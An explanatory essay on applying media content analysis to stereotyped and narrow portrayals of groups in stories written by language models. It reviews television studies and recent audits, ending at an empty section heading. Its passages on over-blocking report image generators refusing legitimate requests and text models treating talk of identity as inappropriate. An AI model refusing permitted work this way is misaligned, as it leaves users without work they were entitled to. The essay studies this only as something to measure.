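# Using media content analysis to measure narrow and stereotyped portrayals of groups in stories written by language models

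## How media scholars count portrayals, and what changes when a model writes the stories

In content analysis, researchers systematically code a sample of texts or images using explicit rules. Media scholars use it to describe how television, film and the press portray women, ethnic minorities, older people, gay people and other groups. In a typical study, they record how many characters belong to a group, what jobs those characters hold and how often they appear as criminals or comic figures. They report the results as percentages, which another team can check by coding the same programmes again.

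Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fiction. Much of the method media scholars use to study how stories portray a group also applies to fiction written by models. The difficulty is that television researchers count programmes that already exist, whereas a model writes a new story for each request, and the wording of the request affects who appears in the story and what happens to them.

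### The working steps, in one study of television

*Window Dressing on the Set* (1979) used content analysis to examine whether the portrayal of women and minorities in television drama had improved since the early 1970s. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal body that studies discrimination, published the report and commissioned the data from researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, who described their procedure in unusual detail.

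A content analysis begins with a population, which is all the texts the researchers want to draw conclusions about. In this study, the population was the drama that the American networks broadcast between 8 and 11 in the evening from 1975 to 1977, including situation comedies, police series and films but excluding variety shows. The researchers sampled five weeks: one in the autumn and one in the spring of each of the 1975 and 1976 seasons, and one in autumn 1977.

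They then chose a coding unit, the thing that receives a code. They coded each character with a speaking part, 5,042 in all. A different unit can change the result. Tukachinsky, Mastro and Yarchi (2015), in *Documenting Portrayals of Race/Ethnicity on Primetime Television over a 20-Year Span*, coded only the regular cast of the most viewed shows and rated 93.6 percent of ethnic minority characters as morally good. They point out that the villains of a crime series change from week to week, so a count of regulars leaves most villains out.

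The next step is the codebook, the written list of categories and decision rules that coders apply. The Pennsylvania codebook covered sex, race, age, occupation, violence and whether a role was comic. It had 60 categories for occupation, six of them for characters without a specific job. Coders could use only information from the episode they were coding. If they remembered from an earlier episode that a character was a teacher, they still had to enter "unknown" unless the current episode mentioned it.

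Training took four to six weeks. The project employed 14 to 20 coders a year, put them in random pairs (never friends, roommates or couples) and gave them ten practice programmes that the staff had already coded. It dismissed pairs whose codes kept diverging. Two of the remaining pairs independently coded each programme in the sample. This allowed the researchers to calculate intercoder reliability, which measures how closely independent coders agree on the same material, corrected for chance. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, reliability for the 1974–76 programmes was 0.90 for race, 0.80 for occupation and 0.66 for comic roles.

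The counting started only after that. The table gives the main results. "Minority" covers Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Island American, and American Indian characters.

| Group | Speaking characters | Share of all characters | Share of 54 occupations in which the group appeared | Occupation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 3,162 | 62.7% | 100% | 13.3% |
| White women | 1,213 | 24.1% | 81.4% | 32.3% |
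| Minority men | 485 | 9.6% | 74.1% | 19.8% |
| Minority women | 182 | 3.6% | 38.9% | 37.4% |

Counts mean little without a baseline, the distribution with which researchers compare the portrayals. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights used several. It found that the share of minority women on screen had risen from 2.3 percent in the 1969–74 seasons to 3.6 percent, but was still far below their share of the population in the census. It also compared groups on screen with one another and found that minority women had the smallest range of jobs.

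Part of the gap in that last comparison comes from group size, since 182 characters would fill fewer occupations than 3,162 even if scriptwriters had assigned jobs at random. A fairer measure is how concentrated each group is in the most common occupations. Excluding characters with unknown occupations, the nine most common categories in the Commission's data cover about 55 percent of white men and 68 percent of minority women. Minority women therefore probably did have a narrower range of jobs, but the difference was less extreme than the table suggests. Minority men made up 8.2 percent of the major characters and 19.3 percent of those in comic roles. That gap is wide, but coders agreed less about which roles were comic than about any other category.

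### Cultural Indicators and symbolic annihilation

The Pennsylvania coding was part of the Cultural Indicators project, which began in the late 1960s and was directed by the communication scholar George Gerbner. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*, the project had three parts. One examined the pressures that shape what broadcasters produce. Another, message system analysis, was the counting described above, which tracked the most common and recurrent images on the screen. The counts were meant to inform the third part, cultivation analysis, which examined whether television contributes to viewers' ideas about the real world. In *Television Violence, Victimization, and Power*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) treated television as an institution that teaches a whole society its conventional values and keeps them stable.

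If viewers learn about their society from television, it matters which groups are missing. Gerbner and Larry Gross introduced the term "symbolic annihilation" in 1976 for a group's absence from the fictional world, and the sociologist Gaye Tuchman soon widened it to include portrayals that trivialise or condemn women. The evidence for outright absence is strong. Bradley Greenberg and Dana Mastro examined 64 fictional prime-time shows from one week in autumn 1996. They found no Native Americans and 20 Latinos, five of them in a single episode of the police drama *NYPD Blue*, according to Michigan State University's *MSU Study Shows Latinos Underrepresented on Prime Time TV* (1998). Tukachinsky and colleagues examined twelve seasons between 1987 and 2009 and found three Native American characters among more than 2,300 regulars, two of whom were the same woman counted in two seasons of *Northern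 Exposure*.

When few members of a group appear, it is also hard to measure how they are portrayed. With 20 Latinos in the sample, one episode can shift every percentage about them sharply. The Cultural Indicators researchers declined to give the Commission separate occupational figures for each minority because, apart from Black characters, there were too few people to count. With a language model, researchers can get enough characters by requesting, for example, a thousand stories about a Native American nurse. But they can't tell from those stories whether the model would ever have written such a character unasked.

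### How a model produces a story

A generation is one text that a model produces in response to one prompt, or request, such as "Write a short story about an employee's first week". In most products, the model also receives system instructions from the company that runs the service, placed before the user's words. These instructions are usually hidden from the user and may set the tone and length or rule out certain subjects.

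Researchers who work with a model directly can write the system instructions themselves. Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2026) did this in *Unequal Voices*, a study of how models portray queer people. In one set-up, they used the system instructions to tell the model to play a person of a stated identity, such as a gay man, talking to a friend, and to answer in 150 to 250 words. The user's message asked only about holiday plans.

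The model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature governs the draw. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the probability of token i is

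p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all candidate tokens j. Suppose, as an illustration, that three continuations would lead the plot towards a deadline, a promotion or a quarrel, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 they become about 69, 26 and 5 percent. A lower temperature makes the likely plot likelier and the rare one rarer.

Changing the temperature can make the same model look narrower or broader, so an audit of variety can compare groups fairly only at the same temperature. Ghosal and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 throughout and drew 100 generations from each prompt, which gave them 18,600 texts for every combination of model and social setting. Chatbot users usually cannot see or change the temperature.

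A model sometimes refuses to write a story or gives advice on respectful writing instead. If refusals are more common when the prompt names a minority, the remaining stories are a filtered sample, and an auditor who discards the refusals without reporting them will describe only that sample. Refusals therefore need their own code and a count for each group.

Developers also update their models and system instructions, sometimes without changing the product's name, so the same prompt may produce a different mix of stories in June than in March. Ghosal and colleagues used four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep, which largely solves this problem for later researchers. However, their results do not directly describe closed commercial chatbots, where hidden instructions and updates matter most.

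### Where the television method breaks down

Researchers who study television assume that there are a finite number of programs, that the programs exist before the researcher asks for them, and that viewers see the same ones. None of these assumptions holds for stories written by a model.

Critics can test a sample when it comes from a finite population. David Blank, the chief economist of the network CBS, objected that a single week of television was no longer typical of a season. Gerbner's team replied with six additional weeks from autumn 1976. The average was 5.9 violent acts per programme, with a range of only 5.6 to 6.4. Blank also attacked the team's definition of violence, but the team could answer his objection about sampling because there was a fixed schedule from which to draw more weeks. A language model has no such schedule, since people can word a request in countless ways and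 each wording can yield countless stories. An auditor therefore has to define a prompt population, the full set of requests that the audit's conclusions are meant to cover, and defend the choice.

The texts also do not exist before the audit. The five Latino characters in that episode of *NYPD Blue* would have been there without the Michigan State study, but a model writes a story because the auditor asks for it, and a request for "a moving story about a gay employee" already suggests that he will face hardship. Ghosal and colleagues kept their prompts deliberately vague to limit this effect. A question about the holidays could lead almost anywhere, so a consistent difference between the answers of a gay and a non-gay persona reflects associations in the model more than anything in the question. Vague prompts reduce the auditor's influence on the story but cannot remove it, because every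 prompt needs some wording.

Counts of television portrayals mattered socially because the shows had a shared audience. Tukachinsky and colleagues could compare the 40 most viewed shows of each season with national surveys of 5,299 white Americans because millions of people had seen those shows. They found that white Americans felt warmer towards Black and Latino people in periods when television gave more characters from these groups high social or professional standing, though with only six survey waves the result is suggestive at best. This design has no obvious counterpart for stories that one person requests and perhaps nobody else reads. Each user normally sees one story, not the pattern across many stories that an audit measures. A percentage from an audit therefore describes what a model tends to write, but not how much of it reaches the public or whom it reaches.

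### Stereotyped and narrow portrayals

A stereotyped portrayal gives a character a trait or role conventionally associated with their group. For example, the only gay man in an office might be a catty expert on everyone's clothes. A reader can recognise this stereotype from a single story.

A narrow portrayal is a pattern across many stories in which a group gets a smaller range of roles, topics or plots than other groups. For example, a model might write a story in which a gay accountant tells his manager that a colleague has mocked his marriage. The accountant is competent and sympathetic, the event is believable, and the story needs no stereotyped traits. But if story after story about gay employees follows this plot, while other employees miss deadlines, train newcomers and compete for promotion, the portrayal of gay employees is narrow. Readers can't detect this from one story, because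 no single story is at fault.

In the television data, the surplus of minority men in comic roles suggests a stereotype, and the short list of jobs for minority women suggests narrowness. In the holiday conversations that Ghosal and colleagues describe, one model wrote as a cis man (a man whose gender matches the sex recorded at his birth) planning a small gathering with ageing parents and siblings, and as a gay man complaining about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". The researchers are concerned about the repeated return to identity when the question did not call for it, though they see nothing wrong with either answer alone.

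One could object that gay people do face more of this conflict, so stories that leave it out would also be inaccurate. Ghosal and colleagues partly agree. They expect more discrimination in stories meant to be about discrimination, but they argue that in an ordinary office setting, queer and non-queer people should mostly talk about the same reports and deadlines. How much portrayals of the two groups can differ and still be realistic depends on the baseline, and reasonable people will choose different baselines.

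The wording of the prompt determines which of these patterns an audit can detect. A marked prompt names the character's group, as in "a gay employee", while an unmarked prompt leaves it unstated, as in "an employee". Marked prompts show how a model portrays a group on request, but only unmarked prompts can reveal symbolic annihilation, because they show which groups the model includes by default. A model might write rich and varied stories about gay employees when asked and never include one otherwise, and an audit limited to marked prompts would not detect that omission.

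### An illustrative audit

A hypothetical audit with invented figures illustrates these choices. It tests whether workplace stories about gay employees dwell on identity conflict.

The auditor writes 40 prompt wordings, each in two versions that differ by one word. A marked version might read "Write a short story about a gay employee whose project is due on Friday", and its unmarked partner leaves out "gay". The auditor gives each version to the same model 25 times, using a fresh conversation each time and the same settings throughout. In this example, the model writes 1,000 marked stories and 1,000 unmarked ones. Using many wordings and repeating each one keeps any single phrase or random draw from deciding the result. But stories from the same wording tend to resemble one another, so the 1,000 stories in each condition provide less information than 1,000 unrelated stories would.

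The coding unit is the story. Coders assign each story one main topic from a list of five: work task, career, colleagues, family, or identity conflict. The codebook needs a rule for identity conflict because a gay character's private life can appear in a story without causing any trouble. In this audit, a story counts as identity conflict only if the character's sexuality, or somebody's reaction to it, creates the main problem of the plot. For example, a story qualifies if the plot centers on a manager asking an employee not to bring his husband to the company party, but not if the husband just calls to ask about dinner.

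The auditor then compares the shares of the five topics in the two conditions. The unmarked stories serve as the baseline, but they can't be treated as stories about straight employees. Many will never mention the protagonist's sexuality, and a few may have a gay protagonist, so coders should record how each story describes the protagonist's sexuality, if it does. The audit measures the effect of adding the word "gay" to a request. To separate that from the effect of naming any identity at all, the auditor would need another set of prompts about "a straight employee", much as Ghosal and colleagues included personas explicitly labelled as cis.

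## The case for keeping media categories and counting at scale

The invented audit records only each story's main topic. A researcher trained in television research would also want to know who appears, what roles they play, who has power over whom, and whether the story uses a known trope, meaning a stock figure or plot. Media scholars have counted such things for half a century, and there is a good case for counting them in model-written stories too.

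One reason to keep media categories is that the theory behind them helps coders decide what to look for. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to see older adults as warm but not very competent, a stereotype that invites pity and protection. An auditor who knows this will check whether stories are kind to their older characters, and also record who helps them and who makes the decisions. Another reason is that outsiders can inspect the categories and object to a particular rule.

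Established categories also allow comparison with older media. White characters held 86.8 percent of the speaking parts in the television drama that the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights examined for 1975 to 1977. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) estimates from first names that between 71 and 84 percent of the characters were white in stories that five language models wrote in 2023. Both figures measure the share of characters who are white. The gap between them, about 3 to 16 points depending on the model and the kind of story, is hard to interpret because an actor on a screen and a name on a page are different kinds of evidence, and the American population changed a good deal in between.

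### What carries over from a codebook for images

Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) have already adapted media categories to generated pictures. Their codebook covers images meant to inform, such as illustrations for news, teaching or health campaigns, and defines four concepts. Over-blocking is the wrongful refusal of a legitimate request, for example when a generator returns a warning instead of a picture for a campaign against child marriage. Flaws are errors such as distorted hands and misspelled labels. Representational bias is the over- or underrepresentation of a group, and presentational bias is the stereotyped portrayal of members who do appear. Television researchers counted both kinds of bias under other names. Over-blocking has no equivalent in their work because they studied broadcast programmes, not responses to requests.

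The codebook comes from a study in which Döring and Shevtsova collected 600 outputs from 15 image generators, all about menstruation and intended for an educational brochure. Two trained coders independently coded 60 images to test reliability. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.86 to 1.00. It was lowest for visual errors and whether a woman was smiling, and highest for over-blocking and whether she wore a dress or skirt. The full codebook is public and includes instructions and visual examples. Döring and colleagues suggest adding variables such as religion, disability and sexual orientation where a study needs them.

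The distinction between who appears and how they appear also works for stories. Over-blocking carries over too, and it supplies the count of refusals that an audit needs for each group. The perfect agreement probably won't carry over. When an image generator refuses, text appears in place of a picture, so the refusal is obvious. A language model returns text either way, and it can refuse partially. It might write the story but leave out the identity that the user asked for, or surround the story with advice on respectful language. *We Don't Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund) generated narratives in Swedish and English and found that the models' safeguards may treat talk of identity as "inappropriate". An auditor of stories therefore needs separate codes for partial and complete refusal.

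The codes for appearance transfer worst from images to stories. Pictures show people's bodies, so coders can usually record skin tone, age and build. A short story may mention none of these, and coders using the image codebook would often have to enter "not codable". But stories, unlike still pictures, have a sequence of events, so coders can count how often a model casts members of each group as the character who has a problem or the one who solves it.

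### Roles and power in half a million stories

Shieh and colleagues built their audit around that division. They wrote 50 everyday scenarios set in the United States: 15 from school, 15 from work, and 20 involving friends, siblings or romantic partners. Each scenario had a power-neutral and a power-laden version. In one pair, the neutral prompt was for a story about an American student who excels in science class, and the power-laden prompt was for one about an American star student mentoring a struggling student. None of the 100 prompts mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation, because ordinary users rarely mention them when requesting stories like these.

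The researchers ran each prompt 1,000 times on each of five models (ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) between August and November 2023, producing 500,000 stories of about 100 words each. These models are now long out of date, so the results are historical, but the method still works on newer ones. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 stories from 23 recent models in ten languages for their dataset StereoTales, and found that the harmful stereotypes usually varied with the language of the prompt.

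Half a million stories were too many to read by hand, so Shieh's team used a version of GPT-3.5 to extract each character's name, pronouns and titles. At first the model missed about a fifth of the gender references and did especially poorly on characters who go by "they". After further training on 150 hand-labelled stories, it found 97 percent of these references.

Two ratios summarise the results. The representation ratio uses the power-neutral stories and shows whether a group appears as often as one would expect:

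R(rep) = p(group) / p*(group)

Here p is the group's share of the characters and p* is its share of a comparison population, in this case taken from the U.S. census. A value of 1 means the shares match. In workplace stories, the median across the five models was 1.34 for white characters and 0.22 for Middle Eastern or North African characters. The researchers had to estimate the comparison figure for the second group from Wikipedia.

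The subordination ratio uses the power-laden stories and shows which role a group tends to fill:

R(sub) = p(group | subordinate role) / p(group | dominant role)

A ratio above 1 means that the group appears more often as the struggling student, the patient or the friend who needs money than as the star student, the doctor or the friend who pays. For example, the five models wrote 75,000 power-laden school stories. The struggling student is called Juan in 2,213 of them (2.95 percent) and the star student in 12 (0.016 percent), a ratio of about 184.

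The table shows the same calculation for other common names in the school stories. The second column gives the share of real people with each name who belong to the group.

| Name | Group and share | Power-neutral | Star student | Struggling student | Subordination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White, 83.1% | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | White, 88.0% | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |
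| Maria | Latino, 72.3% | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37.3 |
| Juan | Latino, 86.9% | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184.4 |
| Jamal | Black, 73.4% | 9 | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Amari | Black, 86.4% | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern or North African, 71.2% | 0 | 0 | 134 | undefined |

Maria's row is the most telling because she rarely appears except as a struggling student, and in that role she appears more than twice as often as Sarah. Amari appears more often as a star student, but all of those star students come from PaLM 2, which used the name repeatedly. A high ratio also doesn't mean that a reader will see a name often. Only about 3 percent of the struggling students are named Juan.

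The last of the media categories, the known trope, had to be identified by reading the stories, so two of the researchers hand-coded 24 of them for three tropes from the literature: the white savior, who rescues people of colour; the perpetual foreigner, who never quite belongs in America; and the noble savage, an Indigenous person portrayed as simple, pure and rooted in the past. They initially agreed on 75 percent of the codes. Most disagreements arose because a story could fit two tropes, so they changed the scheme to allow this and then reached consensus. A sample of 24 stories can show that the tropes occur, but not how often.

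For rare groups, searching for words gave more reliable numbers. The word "Inuit" described a character in 13 of the 500,000 stories, and in 12 of those the character was a sick patient. "Gay" described someone in nine stories and "transgender" in three, while "lesbian" and "bisexual" never did. All three transgender characters had lost their homes after coming out. These counts detect what Gerbner and Gross called symbolic annihilation.

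### What a first name can show

The results on race depend on first names, and these are weak evidence. Shieh and colleagues matched each name to the voter registration records of about 27 million people in Florida, who had stated their own race. They did not assign each character to one race. They used fractional counting, in which a name contributes to each group in proportion to the people who bear it:

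share(race, name) = p(name, race) / p(name)

A character called Juan therefore counts as 0.869 of a Latino character, and the remaining 0.131 counts toward other groups. Averaging a group's fractions over all characters gives its share of the characters in the stories. The Florida records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern, North African or Pacific Islander people, so for these groups the team used the countries of origin of people with Wikipedia pages.

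Some of the results are odd. Akira comes out as 61.5 percent Black and Rohan as 60.5 percent, though in a story Akira is more likely to be Japanese and Rohan Indian. Pierre is 67.9 percent Black, probably because many Haitian Americans live in Florida, and Liz is 79.9 percent Latino. Such errors can have a large effect on the results for a small group. The nine most common "Black" names in ChatGPT 4's stories belong to 166 subordinate and 24 dominant characters, a ratio of 6.9. Pierre and Rohan account for 69 of the 166. Without them the ratio drops to about 4, so subordinate characters still outnumber dominant ones, but by much less.

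Names can also obscure a character's race. In one story in the dataset, a Native American character called Dale teaches a friend to make dreamcatchers, but his name alone would classify him as mostly white. The coding of tropes has the reverse problem, because the team treats a mentor called Charlie as a white savior although the name is only 31.3 percent white.

The size of the effect depends on how the fractions are used. A character named Sarah counts as 83 percent white, with the remainder split among the other groups, and Sarahs are so common that these small fractions outweigh the rarer names. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases*, a later version of the study, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues report a median subordination ratio of 0.45 for Asian women in school stories, meaning they are more often the star than the struggler. The team also calculated the ratio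 using only names above a given likelihood of belonging to the group, repeated this for every threshold from 1 to 100 percent, and took the median. This gives 172.6 for Asian women in ChatGPT 4's school stories. The claim that models are hundreds or thousands of times more likely to subordinate minorities comes from this second measure. Both measures are legitimate. The first covers every character whose name an Asian woman might have, while the second gives much more weight to characters whose names a reader would recognise as Asian.

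The team answers the main objections. A fictional character cannot state a race, so only the signals in the text are available, and experiments on hiring and online advertising have found that names alone can trigger discrimination. Fractional counting avoids forcing a name like Joy into one group, and taking the median over all thresholds avoids an arbitrary cut-off. For Indigenous characters, the researchers searched for terms such as "Native American" instead of relying on names, which is how they found Dale. They also argue that Wikipedia's Western slant should have made Middle Eastern names look more like white ones in the results, but they found the opposite. These replies justify using names to study how a reader might perceive characters, but not treating a name as good evidence of who a particular character is.

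### Nationality as a check on names

Better evidence comes from stories that state where a character is from. Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, searched the same 500,000 stories for non-US countries and nationalities. They found mentions in 26,774 stories, but most had nothing to do with a character's origin. Simple word matching cannot distinguish a Mexican patient from Mexican food, or Michael Jordan from the country. When the researchers tested it on 611 hand-labelled examples, only 59 percent of the nationalities it gave to subordinate characters were correct. A language model they trained for the task reached 98 percent.

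That left 9,710 stories with a foreign or foreign-descended character. Only 210 were power-neutral. In the power-laden stories, 8,919 references were to the subordinate character and 145 to the dominant one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Italian characters made up 42 percent of the dominant references, and nearly all of them were teaching someone to cook Italian food. No African nationality appeared in a dominant role. Since this count uses no first names, it shows that the pattern in the earlier study is not just a product of Florida's voter records.

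Nguyen and colleagues also used counts to measure narrowness. The prompts contain 150 character slots (50 neutral, 50 dominant and 50 subordinate), and the researchers grouped countries whose characters tended to fill the same ones. They then calculated each group's entropy, which is high when characters spread evenly over many slots and low when they crowd into a few:

H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k),

where p(k) is the share of a group's characters in slot k. The maximum for 150 slots is 7.23. For India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine the value was 2.75, equivalent to about seven equally common slots, and 59 percent of their characters were new employees whom an American software developer mentors. For a group that includes Mexico, China and South Korea it was 4.66, equivalent to about 25.

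One weakness of the 61.5 ratio is that the prompts call the dominant character American and give the subordinate character no nationality, so a foreigner fits more easily into the subordinate role. To test whether the models were favouring whichever country the prompt named, the researchers generated another 292,500 stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, this time giving the dominant role to someone from each of 195 countries. If the wording explained everything, stories about a star student from Iran should include struggling foreigners as often as stories about an American one. But a subordinate character of another nationality appeared in 1.4 percent of the stories about people from the United States and in about 0.05 percent of the rest. The prompt's wording therefore can't fully explain the ratio, though a prompt that gave neither character a nationality would be a cleaner test.

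The newer model, or the change from "American" to "from the United States", probably reduced the pattern. The researchers also argue that the change of model made little difference, because 1.4 percent is close to the 1.8 percent they calculate for the 2023 models. But that 1.8 percent is a share of all 500,000 stories, half of which have no subordinate role. The 2023 figure is about 3.6 percent among the power-laden stories alone.

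### Who solves the problem

In the studies of race and nationality, the prompts assign the characters' roles, including that someone will struggle. Sojib and colleagues left the plot to the model. They asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 for 500-word stories about 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends. Each prompt asked for a story "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person", and they ran it three times on each model, producing 594 stories. Claude Opus 5.5 then coded each story for the protagonist's estimated age, who mainly solved the central problem, and whether any helper was older, younger or about the same age.

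When the prompt gave no age, the median protagonist was 30, and only 6 percent were between 40 and 59. Older protagonists received help from a younger person in 55 percent of their stories and from a peer in only 8 percent. Younger protagonists received help from an older person in 30 percent of their stories. These figures fit the theory that people see older adults as warm but in need of care.

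The results were less clear for the code that records who solves the problem. Older protagonists solved it themselves in 46 percent of stories and younger ones in 57 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. Nearly all of the difference came from Llama, where the figures were 33 and 64 percent. Gemini and GPT-5 showed almost no gap. Protagonists in the stories "for a person" solved the problem themselves most often, at 68 percent, which suggests that mentioning any age, young or old, may make a model more likely to write a plot about needing help.

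The researchers acknowledge most of the limits of their evidence. A story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader, and nobody checked the automated codes against human judgement. The researchers also draw on the distinction between hostile ageism, which treats older people as a burden, and benevolent ageism, which treats them kindly but assumes they are incapable. They used it to interpret stories they read themselves but did not report it as a count, so the study doesn't show what share of the stories was benevolently ageist.

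### What the list leaves out

Coders can record only what the codebook lists. In one of the ageing stories, a daughter decides to renovate her father's house and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". A code for the helper's age records a younger helper, just as it would if she had shown him how to use a bus app, so the count doesn't distinguish helping someone from overruling him. It also misses the phrase "despite her age" in a story whose heroine is competent and gets what she wants. The researchers noticed that Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur, but no category recorded this.

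The same thing could happen in the illustrative audit of workplace stories. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 of the 1,000 stories about gay employees end with a manager thanking the employee for his courage, compared with 15 of the 1,000 unmarked stories. The codebook has five topics and no code for endings, so coders would file these stories under identity conflict, career or colleagues, and the most repetitive feature of the set would not appear in any percentage.

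Defenders of the approach can reply that a codebook can be revised. The 2026 audit *Who is feared and who is protected?* examines stories about migrants and separates those who frighten others, those who are afraid themselves, and those portrayed in a way that counters a threatening image. A count of words for fear would not distinguish between these groups. Researchers can also read some of the stories before settling on the categories, as Shieh and colleagues did with their tropes.

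Saving the stories also makes later corrections possible. Shieh's team had no category for national origin, so it did not count the 8,919 subordinate foreigners in its data. Because the team had published all 500,000 stories, Nguyen's group, which included two of the original researchers, could later code them for national origin. Published stories give researchers who study model-written fiction something close to the fixed body of work that television researchers had. However, someone still had to suspect that nationality mattered before the group could count it.

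## The case for comparing whole sets of outputs without a codebook

An auditor can also work without a codebook by collecting many outputs about each of two groups, using statistics to find where they differ, and only then deciding what the differences mean. Bias can lie in a pattern shared by many stories that are each harmless, and codes applied to single stories will not reveal it. Models also have habits that nobody would expect from studying television, so a codebook based on television research may miss them.

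Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, describe one of these habits. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with a prompt that gave only the nationality and a length of 1,500 words. The great majority of the 11,800 stories had the same plot. The protagonist lives in or returns to a small town, then resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. Any one of these stories could be charming on its own. Coders using a television codebook would have recorded the characters' jobs and ages but missed the shared plot.

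Le Jeune and colleagues make a similar point about fairness tests. Most tests of free-form writing score one output at a time and look for something offensive, which current models rarely write. In the team's StereoTales dataset, each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the model filled in the rest. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story. The team kept the pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2:

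lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Here a is the attribute in the prompt and b is an attribute the model added. A lift of 2 means that b is twice as common among characters with attribute a as among characters in general. All 23 models placed non-binary characters disproportionately in the arts and creative industries, and 12 gave Jewish characters financial professions. A panel of 247 people in the UK judged between 20 and 45 of each model's associations to be harmful stereotypes, and larger or more capable models did no better. This design falls between a codebook and an open comparison, because the researchers could find unexpected pairs of attributes, but only among the 79 values they had chosen in advance, which left them no way to detect unexpected plots.

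### Letting the texts supply the list

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) found in *Marked Personas* that fixed word lists can mislead badly. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 short portraits of imagined people from 15 combinations of race and gender, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They then counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans. By this count, GPT-3.5's portraits of white people were more stereotypically Black than its portraits of Black people, because the model often described white people as tall and athletic, and both words are on the list for Black Americans. The hostile words on that list, such as "lazy" and "violent", never appeared. The count also missed language that distinguished the portraits of Black people, such as mentions of resilience and of hair worn as a crown.

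Their alternative, called Marked Words, needs no list. For each word, a program compares the odds of finding it in texts about the group with the odds of finding it in texts about an unmarked group, such as white people or men:

δ = log[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − log[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are their total word counts. The prior, a, reflects how common the word is in the dataset's other texts, and A is the sum of the priors for all words. The prior pulls the estimates for rare words towards zero, so a word that occurs twice in one set and never in the other does not top the list. Dividing δ by its standard error gives a z-score, and the program keeps words with a score above 1.96. For a combined group such as Black women, a word has to pass this test against both the white personas and the personas of men.

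Suppose that in the illustrative audit, the word "courage" appears in every story that ends with the manager's thanks and in no others. In the invented figures, that is 600 of the 1,000 marked stories and 15 of the 1,000 unmarked ones. If we count stories instead of words for simplicity and leave out the prior, the odds of the word appearing are about 98 times higher in the marked set, with a z-score of about 17. The word would come near the top of the list even though nobody had written a code for endings.

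In the real data, the words that distinguished Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "almond-shaped". For Black women they included "strength" and "resilience", and for nonbinary people "identity", "norms" and "expectations". None of the distinguishing words in the main results was negative on a standard sentiment scale, so a search for hostile language would have found nothing. The researchers then generated 30 stories for each group. Apart from explicit descriptors, the only words that distinguished the unmarked groups were neutral, such as "town" and "shop". The distinguishing words for Asian characters included "martial arts", and those for marked groups more generally, especially women of colour, included "determined" and "worked hard".

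Researchers must still choose beforehand which group to treat as unmarked. A cut-off of 1.96 also lets through about one word in forty by chance, so a large vocabulary will always produce some distinguishing words, and a short list of weak ones is little evidence of a real difference. However, the broad pattern has held up in newer models. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that, across five models, self-descriptions by nonbinary personas contained more marked words and were less varied in meaning, while those by male personas were among the most varied.

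### What two scales leave out

Some researchers keep a psychological theory but apply it to the model's own words. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, used the theory that people judge social groups mainly on warmth and competence. They first asked 97 people and three models from 2023 and 2024 how society sees seven groups: women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, arranged the groups much as the people did, although the models' ratings were more positive overall. Women scored highest on warmth and men on competence, and the people described nonbinary people most negatively.

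The researchers then used five prompts to generate stories and character descriptions. They used a psychological dictionary to assign the nouns, verbs and adjectives to warmth or competence. If a word wasn't in the dictionary, they measured how close its meaning was to key terms such as "friendly" and "capable". The pattern was less consistent in these texts than in the survey. Their clearest finding came from comparing how often words appeared for each group. All three models frequently used words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", for nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians. In one story, villagers condemn a bisexual character as a threat to their morals.

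Neither the warmth scale nor the competence scale measures hardship, since a character can suffer and still be both warm and competent. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked three models for 50 characteristics of each of 87 social categories, such as nurses or rich people. Warmth and competence covered about 54 percent of the answers from ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63 percent of those from Llama 3. A scheme of 14 dimensions, including health, appearance and beliefs, covered between 88 and 94 percent. This result favors codebooks, because it means a longer list captures most of the traits a model will name. But plots are harder to list in advance than traits, and a list of traits would miss the small-town plot that Rettberg and Wigers found.

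### Measuring sameness directly

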